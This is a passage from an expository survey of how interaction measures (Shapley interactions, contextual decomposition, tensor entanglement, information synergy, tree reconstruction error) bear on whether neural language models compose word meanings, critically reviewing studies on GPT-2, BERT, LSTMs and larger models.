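Saphra and Lopez hypothesized that an LSTM acquires this structure by learning short phrases first and then building longer relations on top of them. To test this, they created an artificial language with one long-distance rule, modelled on the way "either" leads to a later "or". An opening symbol comes first, then a span of k random symbols, then a closing symbol. The rule doesn't depend on which symbols are in the span, so a model could predict the closing symbol perfectly by detecting the opening one and counting to k.

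The corpus had a million symbols and a thousand instances of the rule, with spans drawn from a list of one hundred. In one version of the corpus, the spans appeared only inside the rule. In the other, each span also appeared a thousand times elsewhere, so the model could learn it as a familiar phrase, much as a reader knows "Socrates is mortal" before reading "either Socrates is mortal or not".

| | Span appears only inside the rule | Span is also familiar from elsewhere |
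|---|---|---|
| How often the closing symbol follows the span in training | always | about 1% of the time |
| Learning to predict it across spans from training | slower | faster |
| Predicting it across new random spans | better | fails to generalise |
| Interdependence of opening symbol and span | lower | higher, and rising during training |

Familiar spans helped the model learn the rule faster but made its use of the rule depend on those spans. Saphra and Lopez isolated the opening symbol's contribution and found that the model trained with familiar spans linked that symbol to the closing symbol earlier in training than the model trained with unfamiliar spans did. But its prediction also depended on reading the span, and its confidence rose with each symbol in the span. The model trained with unfamiliar spans predicted the closing symbol with high probability from the opening symbol alone.

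Faster learning does not by itself show that the model was building on its knowledge of the span. A network of this kind learns by passing error signals backwards through the text. In an unfamiliar span, every symbol is unexpected and produces a large error signal, which can drown out the signal linking the closing symbol to the opening one. The researchers confirmed that familiar spans produce smaller errors. This alone could speed up learning, but it would not explain the model's reliance on the span, so their argument also needs the interdependence scores.

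Saphra and Lopez conclude that the long-range relation is "built compositionally" from familiar parts. The result can also support nearly the opposite conclusion, because the model with high interdependence failed to apply the rule to new spans, while the model with low interdependence had something closer to a general rule. Their preprint, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), put more emphasis on this failure, saying the experiments demonstrate that high interdependence can hurt generalisation. In a footnote to the final paper, they acknowledge that a rule that works for any span reflects another aspect of compositionality, called systematicity.

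The spans were random strings that the model could learn only by rote. English phrases are predictable for other reasons, such as grammar and topic, and Saphra and Lopez say they cannot be confident that familiar ones would have the same effect.

### Word pairs in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi and colleagues took passages from the same Wikipedia corpus, cut them to 20 tokens and estimated the STII for pairs of tokens. Exact scores would have taken too much computation, so they averaged over a random sample of token orders. They divided the length of each interaction vector by the length of the output vector for the intact passage, so a score of 0.5 means the interaction vector is half as long as the output vector.

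The paper introduces the measure using logits, but in the text experiments the team applied softmax to the outputs to make scores comparable across passages. The scores therefore measure interaction in the probabilities, including any that the softmax adds. They also depend on the model's uncertainty, because the interaction is divided by the length of the output. An output that puts all its probability on one word has a length of 1, while one that spreads it evenly over a hundred words has a length of 0.1, so the same absolute interaction would score ten times higher in the second case.

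The team replaced removed sounds with silence, but they do not state what replaced removed text tokens. This omission is significant because the choice of baseline took the STII from near chance to near perfect in Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket experiment.

Singhvi and colleagues first measured the effect of two distances: the number of positions between the two tokens, and the distance from the pair to the token that the model was predicting. In both models, scores fell steadily as either distance grew. They infer that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, an unordered collection whose effects add up. But the fall was modest. As either distance went from one to six, GPT-2's average scores went from roughly 0.6 to 0.5 and BERT's from under 0.3 to a little over 0.2, so even the more distant pairs were far from additive.

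To test for an effect of syntax, the team grouped pairs by their combination of the two distances. Within each group, they calculated the Spearman correlation between syntactic distance and the STII. This correlation compares rankings, so it is −1 if the pairs closest in the tree always have the highest scores, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. They reported only groups where the correlation was statistically significant and at least one pair of words had a direct grammatical link.

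| | Cells reported | Negative | Positive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 15 | 0 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| BERT | 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.09 to 0.04 |

Every correlation reported for GPT-2 is negative, as expected if grammatically close words interact more. In the paper's introduction, the team call this "a strong correlation", but the correlations are very small. Squaring −0.09 gives 0.008, so even in the cells with the largest effect, the ranking by syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking by interaction. About 1,500 pairs are enough to make a correlation of −0.05 statistically significant.

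The true relationship might be stronger than the measured correlation. Words a few positions apart can differ in syntactic distance by only a limited amount, and errors in the automatic parses and the sampled scores would both weaken the correlation. The agreement among the fifteen cells is also evidence of a relationship, though weaker evidence than fifteen separate experiments would give, because the same pair of words can appear in several cells with different words to predict. The results suggest that GPT-2's interactions have some connection with syntax, or with something that correlates with it, but not that syntax mainly determines the scores.

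Word class is one possible confound. Unlike Saphra and Lopez, the team did not separate predictable function words from nouns and adjectives. A determiner and its noun are grammatically close and also highly predictable, so a difference between word classes could look like an effect of syntax.

Jumelet and Zuidema found stronger agreement between interaction and grammar in RoBERTa, but their evidence is inconclusive because they didn't separate their results by distance between words. A word and its grammatical parent are often neighbours, and neighbours interact more in both GPT-2 and BERT. RoBERTa had also been trained to judge acceptability, which might have made grammar matter more to its output.

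### The reversal between versions

Earlier versions of the study by Singhvi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about syntax. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a workshop version from 2023, found the link with syntactic distance in masked models, while autoregressive models favoured recent words. A 2024 preprint also concluded that masked models rely more on syntax and less on position. In the paper published in 2025, the autoregressive model shows the consistent link, and the masked model's results are mixed.

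| Version | Interaction follows syntax more in | Interaction is higher within multiword expressions in |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 workshop version | masked models | autoregressive models and, to a lesser degree, masked models |
| 2024 preprint | masked models | masked models, and autoregressive models for more distant context |
| 2025 paper | autoregressive models | both |

The maximum passage length fell from 50 tokens in the preprint to 20 in the published paper, which also describes the procedure for estimating the scores differently. Either change in method could affect the scores, because shortening a passage changes which words are available as context, and sampling can introduce error. The team do not discuss the reversal, so its cause is unknown.

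The 2023 explanation was that autoregressive models naturally favour recent words, so syntax can have more influence in masked models. In 2025, the team suggested that masked models handle position in less intuitive ways, which obscures the relationship with syntax. They also noted that the new result agrees with the LSTM study, since that LSTM was autoregressive too. Both explanations are plausible, but they add little support because either outcome was easy to explain afterwards. With correlations this small, a modest change in method might reverse which model appears to follow syntax. The finding needs independent replication before anyone can rely on it to compare the two types of model.

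### Idioms and other fixed phrases

The idiom result is more consistent across the three versions. All report higher interaction within multiword expressions in both types of model, but they differ on where the effect is greatest.

For this experiment, Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger that finds multiword expressions and labels them strong or weak. In a strong expression, the words change their meanings substantially. For example, neither "close" nor "call" has its usual sense in "close call". In a weak expression, such as "near miss", the words form a familiar phrase but keep their meanings, so "miss" still has its usual sense.

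The team compared pairs of tokens within the same expression with the average for all pairs, again holding both distances fixed. Pairs in strong expressions had the highest scores, followed by pairs in weak expressions and then the average pair. The differences were larger when the model was predicting a nearby token.

Weak expressions provide a partial control for familiarity. If idioms were compared only with ordinary pairs, their higher scores might just reflect that their words often occur together. The words in weak expressions also often occur together, yet these expressions scored lower than strong ones. The team conclude that meaning drives the interactions, not co-occurrence alone.

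Familiarity or something related to it may still explain part of the effect, since weak expressions scored above the average pair even though their words kept their usual meanings. The team also did not match strong and weak expressions for frequency, grammatical form or how easily one word predicts the next, so the strong expressions could have scored higher because they were more fixed or more frequent. Grammar alone probably does not explain the gap between expressions and other pairs. Words in the same expression are often directly linked by grammar, but the correlations with syntactic distance are too weak for this to account for much.

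Pairwise scores are also poorly suited to longer idioms. The idiomatic meaning of "kick the bucket" needs all three words, so much of the interaction may be among the three together. The STII divides this three-way interaction equally among the pairs, so "kick" and "the" would receive as much of it as "kick" and "bucket", although "the" on its own gives a reader little information about the idiom.

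### Two readings of the same score

Singhvi and colleagues interpret high interaction between a modifier and its head as a sign of composition, but high interaction within an idiom as a sign of less composition. These interpretations conflict for "close call", where "close" modifies "call" but the phrase is also an idiom.

The readings are compatible if grammar produces a certain amount of interaction and idioms produce more. Comparing "close call" with "near miss" is a reasonable way to look for the extra interaction, because each consists of a modifier and a noun. The experiment compared averages across a corpus rather than individually matched phrases. But even a difference between well-matched phrases would not show whether the model retrieves a stored meaning for an idiom or uses the context to select an unusual sense of each word and then combines those senses. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*,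 Gomes (2025) looks inside a model for components that handle idioms, which is closer to the kind of evidence needed to answer this question.

Singhvi and colleagues list the correlational design and the restriction to pairs of words as limitations. They propose measuring interactions among larger groups of words, which could be compared with whole phrases in a syntax tree.

### Tokens within one word

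An appendix to the 2024 preprint describes an experiment that the published paper does not include. Tokenisers often split a word into several pieces, and the experiment measured interactions between neighbouring pieces in English, German and Turkish, using XLM-RoBERTa, a masked model trained on many languages. On average, pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general, which fits neither reading well.

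Tokens from the same word are as close in structure as two tokens can be, so their interaction scores should be high if structural closeness raises interaction. The scores should also be high if interaction is stronger in phrases treated as wholes, such as idioms, because the pieces of a word often have no separate meanings to combine. A name split into arbitrary fragments is a clearer example of an unanalysed whole than "close call" is.

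The team suggest that a piece of a word is easy to predict from the rest of the word, so adding it gives the model little new information. This explanation works only if other context makes the piece redundant. Suppose the output is 1 when one or both of two pieces are present, and 0 when neither is. Each piece is then redundant given the other, but the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The team's score is a length, which ignores the sign, so this would count as a large interaction. The score is low only if each piece adds little even when the other is missing, or if their effects are close to additive for some other reason.

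The preprint also reports that interaction tends to be higher when the model's prediction is worse, both within words and for neighbouring tokens in general. If the team used the same division by output length, that could contribute to this pattern, because uncertain predictions have shorter output vectors. A low score within words might then partly reflect confident predictions.

This result may also bear on the syntax experiment. The parser and the language models divide text differently, and in the published study the team assigned a syntactic distance of zero to overlapping tokens, which would include pieces of the same word. If such pieces have low scores in BERT, as they do in XLM-RoBERTa, they would make its correlations more positive. That could help explain why BERT's correlations have mixed signs, but testing this would require a new analysis without those pairs.

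### Vowels and consonants

There is a physical reason to expect interaction in speech. Speakers shape a vowel differently depending on the consonants around it, an effect called coarticulation, so a listener often needs the neighbouring sounds to identify a vowel. Consonants are generally easier than vowels to identify in isolation.

Singhvi and colleagues tested whether interactions follow this pattern in Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model. They used 198 English recordings totaling about 20 minutes, and measured interactions between consecutive slices of sound near the boundaries between speech sounds. Interactions were higher where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. They also tended to be higher for consonants that resemble vowels, such as the "y" sound at the start of "universe", than for those that briefly block the airflow, such as "p". Distance could not explain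 these differences, because the slices were always consecutive.

The boundaries are approximate, since speech changes continuously from one sound to the next. Still, the result shows that interaction can reflect something other than grammar or idiomatic meaning. One input can help resolve an ambiguity in another. This also happens with words, as when "river" helps a reader interpret "bank" whether or not the two words are close in the syntax tree.

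### Larger models

GPT-2 and BERT are tiny by current standards, and Singhvi and colleagues warn that the details of their results may not apply to leading models. More recent studies have measured interactions in larger models, but for other purposes.

The study closest to the idiom experiment is *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, by Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025). They gave models pairs of sentences such as "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive" and "The faculty meeting was a war", and asked whether the first implies or contradicts the second. They calculated interactions for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have seven billion and three billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for BERT. In two examples that Mistral answered correctly, the individual inputs favoured the wrong answer, but the interactions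 among them outweighed them.

The inputs were whole phrases rather than words, along with an explanation of the answer and labels for the ideas that the metaphor connects, such as "conflict" and "discussion". The experiment therefore does not test whether words within a metaphor interact more than words in a literal phrase. The dataset included idioms, but the team used only its metaphors. Computing time was a major constraint, since even with at most 12 inputs per example, a model needed about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor to process roughly 172 examples.

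*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares interactions between tokens across several open models, using prompts for which the models predict the same next token. Interactions shared by two models tend to involve few tokens, while those found in only one model more often involve many. This suggests that findings about pairs of tokens may carry over between models better than findings about large groups. But the study does not compare the shared interactions with syntax, and even pairwise patterns can vary between models, as they do between GPT-2 and BERT.

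Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge two limitations, the restriction to pairs and the lack of causal tests. Both are less of a problem in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), which uses Llama-3.1-8B and prompts about dates. In one prompt, a conference takes place between January 13 and March 13, which is the same length of time as between May 13 and another date, and the model has to supply "July". The answer depends on three months, A (January), B (March) and C (May). The model needs to add B − A, here two months, to C.

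The study separates the model's internal activations into parts due to single months, pairs of months and all three, using a statistical method called functional ANOVA. For a pair, the calculation resembles the four-run difference, but with averages in place of removals. If Φ is the activation and E is an average over all the months not held fixed, the interaction of A and B is

E[Φ | A, B] − E[Φ | A] − E[Φ | B] + E[Φ].

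In the middle layers, the interaction of A and B was organised by the difference between them, so pairs of months two apart had similar interaction vectors. In later layers, the three-way interaction was organised by the correct answer. When the researchers kept only the causally relevant three-way interaction, the model performed better on the task. An interaction can therefore have identifiable content, such as "two months", as well as a size. The studies of grammar and idioms measured only size. Month arithmetic also has a known formula to compare the content with, and English phrases generally don't.

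## The view that interaction is evidence of composition

A system that only adds up the effects of separate words cannot capture some differences in meaning. A model that captures them must combine words in some other way, and interaction scores should show where it does so. Jumelet and Zuidema similarly argue that interactions allow a network to represent its input hierarchically, as phrases within phrases. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, the preprint of their study, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) also interpreted the link between interaction and syntactic distance as a sign that the model relies on syntax.

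### Word order and negation

The simplest way to make a vector for a sentence is to add the vectors of its words. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (Kartsaklis, 2014) reviews this method and its alternatives. As noted earlier, addition gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector. GPT-2 and BERT also add a vector for each word's position before their first layer, but the two totals are still the same because both sentences contain the same three words and the same three positions. To tell the sentences apart, a model has to combine "dog" with its position or grammatical role by something other than addition.

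That argument concerns the interaction between a word and its role, and it doesn't require "dog" and "man" to interact with each other. Suppose a system doubles the vector of whichever noun comes first, then adds all the vectors. One sentence becomes 2·dog + bites + man, and the other becomes 2·man + bites + dog. The two results differ according to who did the biting, but each noun's contribution depends only on the noun and its position, not on the other noun. Tensor-product encodings, which multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding, work similarly. Some non-additive operations also ignore word order. Kartsaklis points out that multiplying word vectors element by element is one of them.

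Negation is a better argument for interaction between words. "Not" lowers the sentiment of "good" but raises that of "bad", so its contribution cannot be fixed, and no increasing transformation of the output removes this reversal. A short phrase is negative if it contains "not" or its adjective is "bad", but not both, which is the XOR function. Kartsaklis uses XOR to show what neural networks add to composition, since no linear map can compute it but a network with one hidden layer can.

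A model can still do well on ordinary text without such an operation. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained two models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly, and a logistic regression that used only the set of words in each review classified 83.2% correctly.

### Contextual decomposition

The same study introduced contextual decomposition, the method that Saphra and Lopez later used to measure interdependence. It relies on the multiplications inside an LSTM. At each word, the network multiplies a gate by a proposed update to its memory. Let i_p and g_p be the parts of the gate and the update that come from a chosen phrase, and let i_r and g_r be the parts that come from the rest of the text. Then

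(i_p + i_r)(g_p + g_r) = i_p g_p + i_p g_r + i_r g_p + i_r g_r.

Murdoch and colleagues interpret the two middle terms as interactions between the phrase and its surroundings. They credit the phrase only with i_p g_p and repeat the calculation at every word. They then multiply the phrase's share of the final hidden state by the output matrix to get a score for the phrase's own contribution to the prediction.

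Such scores can show that parts of a phrase have opposite sentiments. "Used to be my favorite" is negative overall, although "favorite" is a positive word. Four earlier methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral because their word scores included some of the effect of the context. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

To study negation, the team subtracted the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

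interaction = score("isn't a bad film") − score("isn't") − score("a bad film").

They did this for phrases of fewer than ten words with a negation near the start. The interactions clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", and the values for both kinds lay towards the extremes of the range for all short phrases. When they instead removed words by replacing their vectors with zeros, the values for the two kinds overlapped around zero.

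Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation. Their evidence is better than a single high score because, across many phrases, the interaction went in the direction expected from the meaning of the negation. But they took the phrases from the LSTM's training data, so the network could have learned the sentiment of some of them individually.

They also compared the method's vectors for words and interactions. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", which suggests that the network treats different negations alike. Shared positive sentiment doesn't fully explain why a sentiment model would group these phrases, because the neighbours of "entertaining", which is also positive, were ordinary adjectives such as "intelligent" and "engaging". The team present this comparison as anecdotal.

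### Trees of phrases

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of network and used it to build trees. The method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores each word, then builds groups by adding neighbouring words, prioritising the additions that raise a group's score most. In the paper's illustration, "very" first joins "good" to make a very positive phrase, and "not" then turns the whole phrase negative. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) contrasts this bottom-up approach with HEDGE, which works from the top down.

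ACD would produce a tree for any model, even though the trees look like a record of the model building phrases. As Singh and colleagues note, the procedure needs only a way to score groups of inputs. If the scores were additive, the gain from adding a word would be that word's own score, and the tree would grow outwards from the highest-scoring words. The order in which words join is therefore weak evidence of how a model combines them.

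The scores within a tree are more informative and can reveal mistakes. In one review, an LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary", as negative. When ACD joined the phrases, the score became positive, matching the LSTM's incorrect final prediction. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the two phrases.

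In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) require any method meant to reveal composition to be non-additive, meaning that a phrase's score must not simply be the sum of its words' scores. They also require context independence, meaning that a phrase keeps the same score when the words around it change. Without context independence, subtracting the scores of two phrases from the score of their combination doesn't isolate what the combination adds, because each phrase's score may already include some influence from the other.

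Contextual decomposition doesn't meet the second requirement. In the earlier tanh example, a phrase that contributes 1 to the input gets a credit of 0.48 when the rest of the text also contributes 1, but 0.76 when the rest contributes nothing. Jin and colleagues remove most of this dependence by averaging over contexts. In the simpler of their two methods, called sampling and occlusion, they replace the neighbouring words with words sampled from a language model, measure how the output changes when they mask the phrase, and average the changes over 20 samples.

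One test compared the methods' phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases, which the models had not seen in training. For BERT, the correlation was 0.66 for sampling and occlusion, 0.37 for ACD and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. But GradSHAP, which simply adds up word scores, reached 0.60, so a good match with people's ratings is only modest evidence that a method has detected composition.

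### Verbs that act on nouns

A sentiment score is a single number, but the meaning of a sentence includes who did what. One way to account for word order is to treat verbs as functions. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark developed a framework, based on category theory, in which a noun is a vector and a verb is a function that takes nouns and returns a sentence. The sentence's grammar determines which words act on which.

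Kartsaklis gives a toy example with three people. Mary is (1, 0, 0), John is (0, 1, 0) and Bob is (0, 0, 1). The verb "sleeps" is a matrix with one row for each person. A person's row is (0, 1), meaning "true", if they are asleep and (1, 0), meaning "false", if they are not. If only John is asleep, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying John's vector by the matrix gives the second row, (0, 1), so "John sleeps" is true.

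A transitive verb takes both a subject and an object, so it needs a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. Let s be the subject's vector, o the object's vector and V the verb's tensor. The sentence is a vector whose kth number is

sentence_k = Σ_i Σ_j s_i V_ikj o_j.

Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh (2014), in *A Study of Entanglement in a Categorical Framework of Natural Language*, apply the word "entanglement" to the tensor V. They call V separable if it is the product of three vectors, so that V_ikj = l_i m_k r_j, and entangled if it is not. For a separable verb, the formula becomes

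sentence_k = (Σ_i s_i l_i)(Σ_j r_j o_j) m_k.

Each sum in brackets is a single number, so the nouns can stretch, shrink or reverse the sentence vector, but it always lies along m. Researchers usually compare such vectors by the angle between them and ignore their length. "Happy kids play games" and "trembling shadows play hide-and-seek" would then mean the same thing. In the "sleeps" example, the rows of a separable matrix would all be multiples of one vector, so the matrix could not represent John as asleep and Mary as awake. In *Internal Wiring of Cartesian Verbs and Prepositions*, Coecke, Lewis and Marsden (2018) describe this as a loss of information about "who hates who".

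The algebra shows that a verb needs an entangled tensor if its nouns are to affect the direction of the sentence vector. But this entanglement belongs to the verb's tensor and is not a score for two inputs. To see the difference, calculate the interaction between subject and object with zero vectors as the baseline. Removing either noun makes the sentence vector zero, so the four-run difference is

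I = sentence − 0 − 0 + 0 = sentence.

The interaction equals the sentence vector whether the verb is separable or entangled. The measure used by Singhvi and colleagues, which divides the length of the interaction by the length of the output, would give a score of 1 in both cases. A verb that carries almost no information about its subject and object can therefore produce a high interaction score.

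### Nearly separable verbs

Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh expected verbs built from real text to be entangled. To build one, they found the verb's occurrences in a large collection of web text, multiplied each subject vector by the corresponding object vector, and added up the results:

V_ij = Σ s_i o_j, summed over all occurrences.

This gives a matrix, which is easier to store than a full tensor. They then found the closest separable matrix to each verb's matrix (its rank-1 approximation). The average cosine similarity between the verb matrices and their approximations was 0.99, where 1 means identical apart from scale. Their explanation is that the subject vectors depend heavily on one another, as do the object vectors, so more examples add little new information.

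They tested the verbs by comparing the models' similarity ratings with people's. The first test paired sentences that had the same subject and object but different, related verbs, such as "pupils write letters" and "pupils spell letters". In the second, all the words differed. The third used only verbs and objects, with matrices built by another method. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

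| | Same nouns, related verbs | All words different | Verb and object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb vector alone | 0.329 | 0.449 | 0.331 |
| Sum of word vectors | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.379 |
| Element-by-element product | 0.095 | 0.287 | 0.301 |
| Verb matrix | 0.400 | 0.334 | 0.349 |
| Verb matrix reduced to rank 1 | 0.402 | 0.333 | 0.119 |
| Agreement between people | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

In the first test, the verb matrices did better than addition, and making them fully separable did not make them worse. In the second, addition did much better than the matrices, which did worse than a method that ignored the nouns.

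The nearly separable matrices did not give every sentence the same direction because of the way the model turned them into sentences. It copied the dimensions of the nouns into the sentence, using operations from Frobenius algebras, to give

sentence_ij = s_i V_ij o_j.

With a separable matrix, V_ij = l_i r_j, this becomes (s_i l_i)(r_j o_j). Each number still depends on particular parts of the subject and object, so different nouns give different directions. Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh point out that the copying makes the full tensor entangled even if the matrix is not. Their results therefore don't contradict the algebra. A separable matrix adjusts each noun separately, so it can't favour particular pairings of subject and object.

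Leaving out scaling factors, the sentence vector in one of their models reduces to an even simpler form, s ⊙ l + r ⊙ o, where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The subject s and object o each interact with the verb, through l and r, but not with each other. The model can still distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" as long as l and r differ. It scored 0.405 on the first test and 0.428 on the second, at least as well as the verb matrix on both.

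For the third test, the researchers built vectors from text for phrases such as "play flute", treating each phrase as a single word. They then used linear regression to learn matrices that turn the vector for an object, such as "flute", into the vector for the phrase. The learned matrices were far from separable, with an average similarity of 0.48 to their rank-1 approximations. Reducing them to rank 1 cut the score from 0.349 to 0.119, so the model was using its entanglement, but addition still scored slightly higher.

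The success of addition probably reflects the tests more than the nature of language. Coecke and colleagues repeated the second test with newer word vectors, and addition scored 0.699, above the 0.6 they give for agreement between people. A sum of word vectors is the same whatever the word order, so a test on which addition does that well can't depend much on who did what to whom.

### Synergy between attention heads

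Information theory has its own account of a whole that exceeds its parts. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, provide about a target Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information (synergy) is available only from the two together. If Y is the XOR of two coin flips, neither flip alone reveals anything about Y, but together they determine it, so all the information they provide about Y is synergistic. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers should use this decomposition whenever they say that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. The paper notes that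 mutual information supplies only three equations for the four unknowns, so researchers must define one of them, usually redundancy.

Synergy can be present when interaction is zero. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which one reasoning step computes 3x, another computes 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. It describes the two steps as synergistic because neither is enough to determine the answer. The amount of synergy depends on the values x and y can take and on the definition used, but a simpler sum shows that some synergy can be unavoidable. Let Y be the total of two fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. Each flip provides 0.5 bits of information about Y, and both together provide 1.5 bits. Separately, the flips can account for at most 1 bit, so at least 0.5 bits are synergistic.

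Interaction can also be present without synergy. Suppose an output is 1 if either of two words is present and 0 otherwise, which gives an interaction of −1. If the two words always appear together in the data, each one provides all the information that the pair does, so there is no synergy. The two measures can differ because synergy depends on how the inputs vary in the data, whereas researchers measure interaction by removing inputs and observing how the model's output changes.

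Riedl and Rosas cite a study of attention heads, the units within a layer that each perform their own attention calculation. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave several models prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every step as a model generated 100 tokens. They then estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one step to the next for each pair of heads, and used these estimates to rank the heads.

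Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy dominated in the early and late ones. This held for Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and for the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite (alternative feedforward networks that the model chooses between). In Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually.

The team then switched off heads or experts, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter also reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random or highly redundant heads or experts. Reinforcement learning improved a small mathematics model more when the team updated only the more synergistic half of its heads than when they updated a random half or the more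 redundant half. Supervised training showed no such difference.

These interventions are good evidence that the heads matter to what a model does, but weaker evidence that they matter because of their synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which might be more important for other reasons, whereas the random heads come from all layers. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

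Even if synergy is the reason, it is measured between two heads, not two words. The sources are the two heads, and the target is their own future activity. The method does not involve removing a word or measuring its effect on the answer. A single head might combine "not" and "good", which would produce interaction between the words without any synergy between heads. Conversely, the activity of two heads could be synergistic over 100 tokens even if two particular words in the prompt had purely additive effects. The length of a head's output also does not indicate its content, a limitation that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest applying the same framework to individual tokens, which would bring it closer to questions about particular words.

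Riedl and Rosas do make a conjecture about pieces of a prompt. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model might answer "walk" because the distance is short. To answer correctly, it has to combine the distance with the purpose of the trip, which requires bringing the car. Riedl and Rosas predict that models will do worst on questions that require combining information in this way. Removing the middle layers should then hurt performance most on such questions, but the experiments on attention heads did not test this directly.

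### From a requirement to evidence

Composition may require interaction somewhere in a model, but not every interaction is a sign of composition. Multiplying word vectors element by element makes all the words interact, yet it gives the same result in any word order, and it scored below plain addition on all three similarity tests. In the LSTM that misjudged the film review, an interaction between two phrases led to the wrong answer. Even the expected interaction could have another explanation, since a model that has memorised the sentiment of "not", "bad" and "not bad" will show it too.

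The best reply is that the evidence is a pattern of interactions across many phrases. If a model has a general operation for negation, "not" should reverse the contribution of adjectives that have little else in common, including a new adjective as soon as the model has learned its meaning. A model that stores phrases separately could reproduce the pattern for those phrases, but we would not expect it to extend the pattern to others. The negation results from Murdoch and colleagues show this pattern, but only for phrases from the training data. The same result for adjectives that were never negated in the LSTM's training data would be much harder to explain by memorisation.

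## The view that interaction is evidence against composition

People can understand a new phrase because they know what its words contribute to other phrases. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "ten pelps". Someone who doesn't know what a pelp is still knows that ten pelps are more than two, because "ten" means the same thing here as in other phrases. On this view, composition requires each part to contribute the same thing wherever it appears, and interaction measures how much the parts' contributions vary with context.

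Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates shows how much a learner gains from such parts. Suppose a system gives each sentence a number, which is the sum of one value for the name and one for the predicate. A learner sees the first name with all ten predicates, and the first predicate with the other nine names. Those 19 sentences are enough to work out the remaining 81. For name i and predicate j,

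predicted f(i, j) = f(i, 1) + f(1, j) − f(1, 1).

The error in this prediction is f(i, j) − f(i, 1) − f(1, j) + f(1, 1), which is the four-run difference with the first name and first predicate as baselines. Interaction therefore equals the error a learner makes by assuming that each part contributes the same amount everywhere. If the interactions can take any values, the learner has to see all 100 sentences. This fits the reading of idioms as less compositional, since what "break" and "leg" contribute elsewhere does not predict what "break a leg" means.

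But a learner who knew that the values multiply could do just as well. The prediction would be f(i, 1) × f(1, j) / f(1, 1), which also needs only 19 sentences as long as f(1, 1) is not zero. The argument applies to any rule the learner knows in advance, and addition is only the simplest. Any test for reusable parts therefore has to specify how the parts combine.

### Tree reconstruction error

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) makes that choice explicit. The method starts with a set of inputs whose structure is known, such as phrases with their parse trees, and the vectors that a model gives them. The researcher chooses an operation ∗ for combining two vectors and a distance measure. Each word gets an adjustable vector η, and the combined vector for a phrase with the structure ((a b) c) is (η_a ∗ η_b) ∗ η_c. An optimiser adjusts the word vectors until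 the combined vectors are as close as possible to the model's own. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error, which is zero if the model's vectors follow the chosen operation exactly.

The result can depend entirely on the operation. Suppose a model represents four phrases by single numbers:

| | "ball" | "box" |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | 2 |
| "blue" | 3 | 6 |

With multiplication, the values red = 1, blue = 3, ball = 1 and box = 2 reproduce the table exactly, but no choice of values does so with addition. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the absolute errors of any additive approximation must add up to at least 2, an average of at least 0.5 per phrase.

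Letting the method pick the best operation would not solve the problem. Andreas proves that if every input has its own tree, some operation always gives zero error, because the operation can be a lookup table that returns the model's own vector for each pair of parts. A researcher therefore has to restrict the operation beforehand, and the error measures how well the model fits that restriction.

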